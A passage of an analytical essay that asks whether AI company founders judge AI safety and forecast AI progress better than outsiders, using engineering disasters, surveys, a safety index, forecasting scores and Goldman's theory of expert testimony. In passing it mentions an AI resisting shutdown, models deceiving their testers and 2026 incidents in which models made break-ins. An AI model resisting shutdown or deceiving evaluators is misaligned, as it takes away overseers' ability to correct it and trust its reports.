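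In December 2018, Rush dived alone to 3,939 metres in the Titan, and OceanGate announced that the dive had completely validated its engineering. The dive proved that the hull could survive that depth once, but safety depended on how many such dives it could survive. Investigators found that the company had never meaningfully analysed this.

The following April, the owner of another submersible joined a test dive and heard noises like gunshots from one part of the hull. He wrote to Rush that this part probably had a defect. Rush planned up to five more dives, partly to collect more sound data. OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve that summer's trip to the Titanic, and in May a pilot found a crack about four feet long. OceanGate fired the director in July and blamed the trip's cancellation on its support ship.

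Rush then had a second carbon-fibre hull built and trusted sensors on it to give passengers enough warning if it weakened. The readings did change after a dive in July 2022, but the company plotted strain against time instead of depth, which hid the shift. The hull had also become much noisier, and the U.S. Coast Guard notes that seeing this in the dive log didn't require much engineering expertise. The Titan then spent most of the winter outdoors in Newfoundland without the cover that a storage company had offered for $1,750.

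By 2023 OceanGate had no director of engineering, and investigators could not identify anyone who had ever been its director of safety. On 18 June that year, the hull of its submersible Titan imploded at about 3,350 metres, killing Rush and four others. In *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, also blames an inadequate engineering process and a flawed analysis of the sensor data.

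Rush was apparently sincere, since he piloted the vessel himself. He admitted to breaking some rules but thought he had done so "with logic and good engineering behind me". His training probably made that easier for him and his customers to believe.

### What two accidents can prove

These cases are famous because people died. Investigators do not write long reports about founders who overrule a worried engineer and turn out to be right, so we cannot tell from these accidents how often founders ignore good warnings, or whether they do it more than other managers. Adding another well-known disaster, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, would not fix that. Rockets and submersibles also differ from AI models in many of the ways that made Musk's experience a doubtful guide.

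Two cases are enough, though, to show that engineering training does not guarantee that someone can reliably judge whether their own machine is safe. In both cases, judgement failed because officials at NASA and Rush at OceanGate treated having survived earlier trips as proof of safety, and because the people who wanted to proceed had power over the people who objected.

A supporter of builders can fairly reply that the people who gave the correct warnings were builders too. The Thiokol engineers had worked on the boosters, and the specialists who warned Rush built and operated submersibles. The Marine Technology Society notes that one of its founding members was the driving force behind Alvin, a research submersible that has made more than 5,000 safe dives, some of them to the Titanic. A legislator who distrusted all builders because of the Titan disaster would also be dismissing the specialists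 who had been most worth listening to.

Some founders have made whole industries safer. Elisha Otis, who founded the lift company, invented a brake that caught the platform if the rope broke. In 1854 he demonstrated it in New York by standing on a platform while an assistant cut the rope. George Westinghouse's first railway air brake, from 1869, stopped working if a hose burst. Within a few years he had redesigned it so that a loss of air would apply the brakes, and in 1893 Congress required power brakes on trains. Westinghouse had done hazard analysis by asking what would happen when his own invention failed. He and Otis were also selling safety, and they could prove their claims by deliberately causing a failure.

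### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of how engineers developed guidance systems for nuclear missiles, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a pattern that fits the shuttle estimates. The people who produce technical knowledge are fairly unsure of it because they have seen it go wrong. Managers and users who are committed to the technology mostly see the finished results, and they are the most certain. People who distrust the whole institution, or back a rival technology, are the least certain. If uncertainty is plotted against distance from the work, the line dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough. He offered it as a sketch and had not measured it.

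A founder's place on the curve depends on the founder's daily work. Someone who still investigates failed training runs belongs with the producers. Someone who reads summaries, raises money and reassures customers is probably in the trough, because staff tend to drop caveats when they shorten documents. Jensen Huang's "0% chance" that the world will end by 2030 is what MacKenzie might have expected from a committed supplier whose company does not train frontier models. But Dario Amodei also manages and raises money, and he is one of the most vocal people warning about the technology. His years as a researcher might explain this, but if the curve can accommodate any founder in this way, it does not predict much.

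The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen made a more basic objection in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), after observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. In her account, modellers were sometimes worse than certain users at seeing where their models went wrong. They had put years into the models and depended on them for their careers, and some spoke about simulations almost as if they were the real atmosphere. Scientists who worked with weather observations could be more critical. She also found it hard to separate a model's producers from its users, because a climate model has many parts and a person who writes one part takes the others on trust.

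Rocketdyne's estimate supports Lahsen's account. So does the case of Rush, who was more confident in his machine than almost everyone else, though he was as close to it as anyone. Her second point applies even better to AI companies, where no one person produces a whole model. By Lahsen's account, the best judges may be people who work with a model closely enough to see its failures but have not staked their careers on it, such as outside evaluators with good access. The NASA engineers who put the risk from Rocketdyne's engines at 1 in 300 also fit this description.

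### Do AI experts know the safety research?

Severin Field tried to measure how much people who work on AI know about AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports answers from 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. He asked how well they knew certain terms, including two from safety research:

- Instrumental convergence is the idea that an advanced AI system would pursue some of the same intermediate aims whatever its final goal was. For example, almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off.
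- Scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for them to check directly.

Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 58% said the same of scalable oversight. Among academics, the figures were 70% and 63%. People who knew the terms tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

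This supports the view that someone can be good at machine learning without having studied how it might go badly wrong. But the survey is small. About 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and only 16% worked in industry, which is at most 18 people. Field did not report on founders separately. He also ran the survey before the incidents of 2026, and people who had never read about these ideas probably learned some of them from those incidents.

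The respondents also had gaps in their own field. About 43% had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory. Field's results may therefore partly reflect vocabulary, since an engineer can know that an agent might resist shutdown without knowing the term for it.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. His data also fit the opposite explanation, that people who are already worried read about the subject. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and a short reading about AI risk barely changed anyone's mind. Knowing a community's terms does not show that the community is right, as Collins's remark about expert astrologers implies. Still, a founder who dismisses a body of research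 should at least be able to explain its arguments.

The safety researchers in the sample, in turn, knew somewhat less than the others about machine learning itself. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the survey, so they may not be typical.

### Grading the companies

Unlike surveys, which test what individuals know, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is an attempt to judge what companies do. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators.

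| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Governance | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F | No |
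| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

The "existential safety" column covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The companies that make the most capable models got the highest grades in it, but none scored above a D+.

Musk's company, xAI, did badly on the index, although he has warned about AI for longer than any other founder discussed here. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or a procedure for taking dangerous test results into account when deciding whether to release a model. Zuckerberg's company rose from sixth place to fourth, although he has called such warnings irresponsible. A founder's public concern about AI therefore seems to be a poor guide to their company's safety practices, at least as the index measures them.

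There are good reasons to doubt the measurement. The institute relied mainly on public documents and could not verify what companies said, so it had trouble telling a careless company from a secretive one. The five companies that answered its survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering was also one of the indicators and gave the graders more evidence to credit.

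Other indicators measure agreement with the institute's politics. Companies could gain credit for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute had organised. A new indicator covers military use of AI, which people can disagree about even if they agree about the technical risks. The panel included several people known for warning about AI, among them Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. They are qualified to judge, but a panel of less worried experts might have graded more generously. Reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators within each area, so small differences in score mean little.

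The grades are also weak evidence of how a particular model behaves. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they do not certify the safety of models in use. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the two highest-ranked companies disclosed their models' break-ins. The lower-ranked companies may have had similar incidents that they did not find or did not disclose.

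The index is most useful where it reports checkable facts about who can stop a release. Reviewers recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Rush's director of engineering stopped the 2019 expedition but lost his job a few months later.

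### Is working on models the best training available?

Builders can answer much of this by pointing out that AI safety is a young field. No licensing body examines AI safety engineers, and nobody has decades of accident reports to study. An aviation safety expert who has never trained a model may not know what could go wrong with one, so working on models could be the best training available. Huang's view that safety is an engineering matter would also favour the engineers who do that work.

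This reply is partly right. A hazard analyst has to know how a system behaves before listing the ways it could cause harm, and the incidents of 2026 depended on details that people learn by running tests. Older safety fields also grew out of practical work, as Westinghouse's brake did. But AI safety specialists have weaknesses too. Navaie checked ten papers on making AI safe and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. He coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations, which helps but is easier than having outsiders look for flaws.

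"Working on models" covers very different jobs. One engineer may spend five years raising benchmark scores while another spends them trying to make models deceive their testers. Only the second has practised finding failures, though both have built AI. A legislator can ask which kind of work the founder has done, and which failures the founder or the company's staff predicted before they happened.

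AI being a young field also excuses less than builders sometimes suggest. Developers can write down the assumptions behind a release, and let someone outside the project challenge them, without a mature science of AI. Submersible builders had a certification process long before Rush founded his company, but he decided it did not suit a new kind of hull. He was right that the rules had not been written for carbon fibre, but that was a reason to test the hull more.

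## Do people who build AI predict its course better than outsiders?

AI builders' foresight is easier to check than most of what they claim to know, because a forecast with a date on it eventually turns out right or wrong. If people inside AI companies can predict AI's course better than well-informed outsiders, their past forecasts should have been more accurate.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasting researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability someone stated and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 90% to an event that did not happen scores 0.81, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.09. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is higher than that would have done better by always answering 50%.

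The score on a single prediction is weak evidence of skill, because even a careful forecaster who says 90% should be wrong one time in ten. Forecasters are well calibrated if, over many questions, events they give a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. The differences between groups can look small. On a test of questions about real events, the median answer of superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests) scored 0.111, while the public's median answer scored 0.145, according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025).

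Founders seldom give probabilities for their predictions, so listeners usually can't calculate a forecasting score. They can only check whether the predicted event happened by the stated date. A founder who says something will "probably" happen next year can take credit if it does and point to the "probably" if it doesn't.

### Musk's taxis and the bet he ignored

In April 2019 Musk told investors he was very confident that Tesla would have self-driving taxis the following year, with more than a million suitable cars on the road. Tesla had no such taxis at the end of 2020. If "very confident" meant 90%, his forecast had a Brier score of 0.81, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Four years after his deadline, driverless cars from all companies provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert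 AI Panel*. Tesla began a small service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. A month later Musk said it would probably reach half the American population by the end of the year, but it did not.

Musk had the advantages that builders claim when he made these forecasts. They concerned his own company's product, and he could question the engineers whenever he liked. He was still years too early in 2019, and too early again in 2025 after six more years of feedback.

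His forecasts about AI in general have a mixed record. In a 2014 comment on the Edge website, he wrote that there was a risk of something "seriously dangerous" happening within five years, or ten at most. Both periods ended before the break-ins of 2026. But in May 2022 he wrote that artificial general intelligence would most likely arrive by 2029, and that forecast looks much more plausible now than it did then.

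Gary Marcus, the researcher who later testified beside Altman, offered to bet Musk $100,000 that he was wrong. The writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other supporters raised the total to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) listed five tasks in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* and said that AI would have to manage at least three for Musk to win.

| Task | How it looks in December 2026 |
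|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain its characters, conflicts and motives | Models can do this for many films, though a judge might dispute how accurately |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Models can do this for many novels, though a judge might dispute how reliably |
| Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Probably the furthest off, because it needs a capable robot |
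| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Models write programs this long, but "bug-free" is a standard few human programmers meet |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | AI systems do this, even for very long proofs |

One task is nearly settled in Musk's favour, and three others depend on how strictly a judge reads words such as "reliably". With three years to go, he would probably be the favourite to win. Wadhwa and Marcus published their article before he had replied, calling his optimism misleading and complaining that he would not stand by his claims. They were right that he should have put something at stake and about how unreliable the AI of 2022 was, but they seem to have badly underestimated how quickly it would improve.

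Marcus later made a similar mistake. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

Marcus had founded a machine-learning company and sold it to Uber, so the bet is not a clean comparison between a builder and a commentator. It also does not show that Musk had special insight. His taxi forecasts suggest that he nearly always expects technology to arrive early, and anyone who does so will look prescient whenever progress speeds up.

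### How late were the other founders?

Critics of AI companies can point to a poor record of missed deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and counted only one as correct. Three of the four misses came from founders:

- Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
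- Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by then.
- Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year.

Under grading by deadline, a forecast that comes true six months late scores no better than one that comes true after 30 years. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Amodei seems to have been early rather than badly wrong. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and makes forecasts himself, looked at how far off people had been over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had predicted much too little progress, AI experts somewhat too little, and company leaders mostly a little too much. Anyone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

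In January 2025 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. He expected it to take a year or a year and a half. Murphy and colleagues report that when they asked experts about these problems later in 2025, the more sceptical ones mostly didn't mention his claim, and a few dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement. One expert cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. AI solved one in September 2026, about two months after Hassabis's window ended, but OpenAI got there before DeepMind.

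Hassabis's forecast is a good example of what builders can know, because he had seen unpublished work on a particular problem and the president of the institute that set the problem presumably had not. The forecast was also specific enough to check, unlike a founder's general sense that major advances are near.

Todd's comparison may not generalise, because he chose which statements to consider and covered a period of unusually fast progress, which favoured optimists. Optimists did badly in other periods. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon, a founding figure of AI, who wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, gave it three to eight years. The archive collects only failures, so it doesn't show how often builders are wrong, but Simon and Minsky were wrong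 despite knowing more about building AI than almost anyone else at the time.

Founders also seem better at forecasting what a model can do than how soon the world will use it. Hassabis was nearly right about a mathematical problem, while Altman's forecast about agents and Musk's about taxis also depended on employers, regulators, city streets and customers. According to Todd, most forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now, and they were right. The pattern is based on only a handful of cases, but it matters for policy because some rules depend on when a capability exists and others on when millions of people will rely on it.

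### Did experts beat professional forecasters?

Comparing groups avoids some of the problems with comparing famous individuals, because researchers ask everyone the same questions and record every answer. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve forecasts, ran a four-month forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on the threats (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

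Superforecasters and AI experts both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. Some later forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems were no more accurate, judging by their Brier scores.

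| Forecaster | Event | Stated probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| AI experts, 2022 | Gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Todd | AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 | 7% | 0.86 |
| Median expert, 2025 | AI solves one, or helps substantially, by 2040 | 60% | 0.16 |

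The last forecast scored well partly because it allowed 13 more years. All these events happened, so the table favours anyone who expected fast progress. A fair test would include questions where progress was slower than people expected. Still, experts in the tournament were a little less wrong than skilled general forecasters, which is some evidence that knowing the field helps. It isn't evidence about founders, because an AI expert may have spent a whole career at a university.

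### Does working in industry help?

The institute's later expert panel is more relevant to the question. The institute has surveyed it regularly since June 2025, and Murphy and colleagues describe the first three rounds. The 339 experts included computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, among them technical staff at frontier AI companies.

The researchers compared these four groups in pairs on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress, and 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, and many of the comparisons overlap, so the researchers concluded that the groups did not differ systematically. People in industry did not expect faster progress than economists did.

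The result counts against the builders' claim even though most of the outcomes are not yet known, because two groups that make nearly the same forecasts will get nearly the same accuracy scores. But the comparison is weak. Only 57 of the 277 experts in the second round worked in industry, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), and a moderate difference could easily go undetected with groups that small. The comparison also did not separate people who could see unreleased models from everyone else in industry.

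The heads of AI companies did differ from the panel, predicting human-level or better AI between 2026 and 2029. Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", as reported in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave only a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030, the scenario closest to such claims.

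The 23% figure is hard to interpret because the question asked what share of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the best description in 2030. Someone certain that progress would be moderate, but who expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would have given the same answer as someone who thought rapid progress had a 23% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed this out, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

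Company heads have predicted AI's progress in mathematics more accurately so far. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. In 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 75% of them by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports that AI reached 94% by September 2026. He had expected faster progress than most of the panel, but predicted only 32% by the end of 2026.

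Forecasters did much better when they looked only a year ahead. In one survey, the median respondent predicted a top score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the best model scored 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Respondents were also fairly close on ordinary computer tasks and programming, but underestimated the top score on a set of cybersecurity exercises by 20 percentage points. Anyone can extend a trend in published scores, so a founder has little advantage in forecasting a year ahead unless an unreleased model has already broken the trend.

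By spring 2026 some outsiders had become bolder than the experts in their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents forecast the length of the software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. All three groups expected between three and four hours for the end of 2026. METR published a result of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

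Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the same panel's median expert still expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition was strict, requiring AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Musk's prediction of 2029 is 21 years earlier than the median expert's. The experts may turn out to be wrong, but Musk has already made a mistake of this kind about taxis.

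Some outsiders have done at least as well as the founders. Todd estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and other forecasters published in April 2025, and he ranks it among the most accurate predictions. It was too cautious about revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would make $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, but he and his co-authors were studying AI's course full time rather than running a company. METR's evidence from inside Anthropic later surprised them, so inside access still mattered.

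### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and American adults mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

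The two groups did give similar answers about what AI could already do, and in both groups people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The researchers think that the groups have much the same idea of how the labour market works but different experience of AI. For example, 59% of staff said that AI cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of adults who used AI at work.

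The survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults but did not treat the two groups identically. According to 박's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the adults could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did so, depending on the question. The researchers excluded those answers. Staff had no such option, though they could skip questions. When the polling company asked the public again in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%.

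This shows that builders expect more from AI than the public does. Whether they are right depends on what happens by 2030, though the mathematical discoveries of autumn 2026 already make the Anthropic staff's answer look more likely. People who expect AI to achieve a great deal are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, so the staff may have held these views before they joined. The average adult is also the wrong comparison, because a legislator who doubts a founder's forecast can ask a professional forecaster or an independent researcher for another.

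Economic growth may be a harder test of the staff's predictions. The researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, which projected American growth in 2030 of 17.1% for the median staff member and 5.4% for the median adult, compared with the usual 2% or 3% a year. Nobody in the survey had to predict growth directly, and the staff were not speaking for the company. But if builders are better at predicting what AI can do than how fast people adopt it, the staff's answer about discoveries is more reliable than the growth figure derived from their answers.

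### Forecasts of catastrophe

These results don't show who is right about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Researchers can check forecasts of capability within months or years, but they can't check forecasts of catastrophe unless one happens. Scoring catastrophe forecasts after the fact can also reward the wrong person. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years is 10%. One person says 10%, and another, like Jensen Huang with his forecast for 2030, says 0%. Nine times out of ten nothing happens, and then the first person scores 0.01 and the second gets a perfect 0 despite being wrong about the risk. Researchers could tell who was more accurate from hundreds of similar cases, but they can observe only one.

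People in industry do not clearly differ from academics in their views on catastrophic risks from AI. In Severin Field's survey, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that people generally overstate these risks. The average was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. The survey included so few people from industry that the gap between them and academics could easily be chance. Both groups differed much more from safety researchers, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to go into safety research, which may partly explain the difference.

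A founder's forecasts of capability can still help someone else estimate the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progressed rapidly. Ignoring the possibilities between slow and rapid, a legislator who thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance should put the risk at roughly 4%. If a founder's evidence about the speed of progress could raise that 25% to 75%, the risk estimate would double to 8%, without the legislator relying on the founder's opinion of the danger.

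Forecasts of smaller disasters can be checked against what happens. Respondents to the same survey estimated the chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The experts thought that such an event, if it occurred, had an even chance of happening by 2035. A founder who tells a committee that the danger is under control could give a probability for a similar event over the next two years, and a later committee could check it against the outcome.

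### Are entrepreneurs too optimistic?

People who start companies tend to overrate their chances. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, asked nearly 3,000 new American business owners how likely their business was to succeed. 81% gave themselves at least seven chances in ten, and a third gave themselves ten in ten. On average, the owners gave businesses like their own about six chances in ten. Poorly prepared owners were as optimistic as well-prepared ones.

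Roughly half of new American businesses close within five years, so many of these owners must have been wrong. The comparison is inexact, because some owners close a sound business to retire or do something else, and most people in the study were opening small firms rather than technology companies. New owners may also feel obliged to sound confident. But none of that explains why they rated their own prospects so much higher than those of similar firms.

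*Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), by the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, suggests one explanation. In an experiment, volunteers chose whether to enter a market with room for only a few profitable firms. More entered when success depended on skill than when it depended on luck, and many entered even though they expected the entrants as a group to lose money. They seem to have thought about their own ability and forgotten that the other entrants were confident too.

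Founders who are too optimistic about their own products do not necessarily underestimate the dangers of AI in general. Musk has been too optimistic about his taxis but among the most pessimistic founders about AI. These views are consistent, because a person who expects a technology to become very powerful soon has reason to expect both large profits and large accidents. In Field's survey, however, people who wanted artificial general intelligence soon were much readier to agree that we can always switch off AI that misbehaves, averaging 3.4 out of 5, against 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build it. But people may want AI soon because they think it is safe, and probably few of Field's respondents were founders.

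The studies of entrepreneurs give a better reason to worry about what founders think of their own companies. Most entrants in the experiment expected the group to lose. A founder could likewise believe that the race to build AI is dangerous and still feel justified in joining it, thinking that their own company will be the careful one. If several founders think this, each can sincerely warn about AI while adding to the danger. Stockton Rush was similarly confident in his own submersible's hull, which other submersible builders thought unsafe.

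Legislators could look for this bias by copying the 1988 survey. They could ask each founder to estimate the chance that their own company's models will cause a serious break-in during the next year, and then the chance that a typical competitor's will. A company may have good reasons to consider itself safer than average, such as better monitoring, and could explain them. But if every founder rates their own company as safer than the typical competitor, some of them must be wrong.

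## How far should financial interest discount what a founder says?

Founders who judge whether their own companies' models are safe may gain or lose billions of dollars depending on their answer. Listeners usually know this but seldom agree on how to account for it. Some consider only the founder's experience, while others dismiss the founder's opinion because of the financial interest.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman treated interest as one clue among several. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how someone who knows little about a subject can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence:

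1. The arguments each expert gives, including how well each answers the other.
2. How many other experts agree with each of them.
3. What other experts think of their competence, which may show in degrees and other credentials.
4. Interests and biases that might distort what either of them says.
5. How often each has been right before.

A guide for Australian policymakers, the Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy*, recommends nearly the same list in the form of questions.

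Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. No founder has a track record on AI catastrophes, so listeners have to rely on the other four, and interests are among the easiest to check. A senator who cannot follow a paper on training methods can still find out who owns shares in which companies. People probably rely too much on evidence about interests because it is so easy to get.

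Goldman would let a listener decide between two experts on the basis of interest in one case, when the listener has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the other is, and no other basis for choosing. This seldom happens in the dispute over AI, because nearly everyone in it has something at stake and has given reasons that a listener can examine.

### Lying, motivated reasoning and selection

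Lying is the crudest way a financial interest can distort testimony. Goldman thinks subtler distortions matter too, because they make sincere opinions less accurate. In motivated reasoning, people look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence than in welcome evidence, and sincerely reach the conclusion that suits them. A founder who spends a week questioning a bad safety result and an hour questioning a good one will end up too optimistic about safety.

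Founders are a self-selected group, because people who think a technology is too dangerous to build seldom start companies to build it. Even if every founder were honest and careful, founders as a group would therefore worry less than equally well-informed people who chose other work. Some founders, including Dario Amodei, say they started companies because they thought AI was dangerous and wanted careful people to build it. But they too had to believe that building it was better than staying out, so selection still favours people who think the danger is manageable.

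Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for reports sponsored by drug companies. Researchers might have shaded their conclusions to please a sponsor, or companies might have paid only for studies of drugs that already looked promising. We can't tell which from the two percentages, and the drug companies' reports were not necessarily wrong.

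The cause of a founder's bias matters most to someone trying to correct it. Penalties for false testimony deter lies but not sincere mistakes. A founder who sold their shares might reason more fairly, but they would still have once decided that the technology was worth building. To correct for this selection effect, a legislator would have to hear from people with similar knowledge who turned down jobs at AI companies or left them.

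### How much should a statement change someone's mind?

A listener can work out roughly what a founder's statement is worth without knowing whether the founder is lying. The listener needs to estimate how likely the founder would be to say it if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and Goldman applies it to expert testimony using a standard rule of probability:

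new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain AI risk is serious. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A founder who sells the product then says it is safe. The legislator thinks a seller would say this 95% of the time if the risk were not serious and 80% of the time if it were. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 95, or 0.84, so the new odds are 0.21, or a probability of about 17%. The assurance has lowered the legislator's estimate by only about three percentage points.

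The table gives the result for other statements, again with invented numbers and a starting point of 20%.

| What the legislator hears | Chance of hearing it if the risk is serious | Chance of hearing it if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A seller says the product is safe | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 17% |
| The same seller declines to say so | 20% | 5% | 4 | 50% |
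| A founder gives a warning that brings them no benefit | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| A founder gives a warning that also serves their interests | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |

A founder's assurance that a product is safe means little because the legislator would probably have heard it even if the product were unsafe. A founder who sincerely believes in the product whatever the evidence is no more informative than one who lies about it. A founder's refusal to say that the product is safe is much stronger evidence because it is unusual. A committee may therefore learn more from one question that a founder avoids than from several that the founder answers confidently.

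In both examples, the founder is equally likely to give a warning if the danger is real. The estimates differ because the self-interested founder would also give one in 40% of cases where there is no danger, compared with 10% for the other founder. People who argue about a founder's motives are arguing about this rate of false warnings, although they rarely put it that way. A legislator who cannot tell which kind of founder is speaking, and thinks each equally likely, should use the midpoint, 25%. The estimated probability that the danger is real is then about 38%.

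Even the self-interested warning raises the estimated probability of danger above 20%. It would lower the estimate only if founders were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. A warning that is good for business therefore deserves less weight, but it is not evidence that the danger is unreal.

The same arithmetic applies when founders agree with each other. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, however many followers there are, because they would agree with him even when he was wrong. Suppose Amodei's warning has moved the legislator's estimate to 60% and Sam Altman then endorses it. If Altman was equally likely to endorse the warning whether it was true or false, the estimate should stay at 60%. If he was twice as likely to endorse a true warning as a false one, the estimate should rise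 to 75%.

### Do sellers play down the danger?

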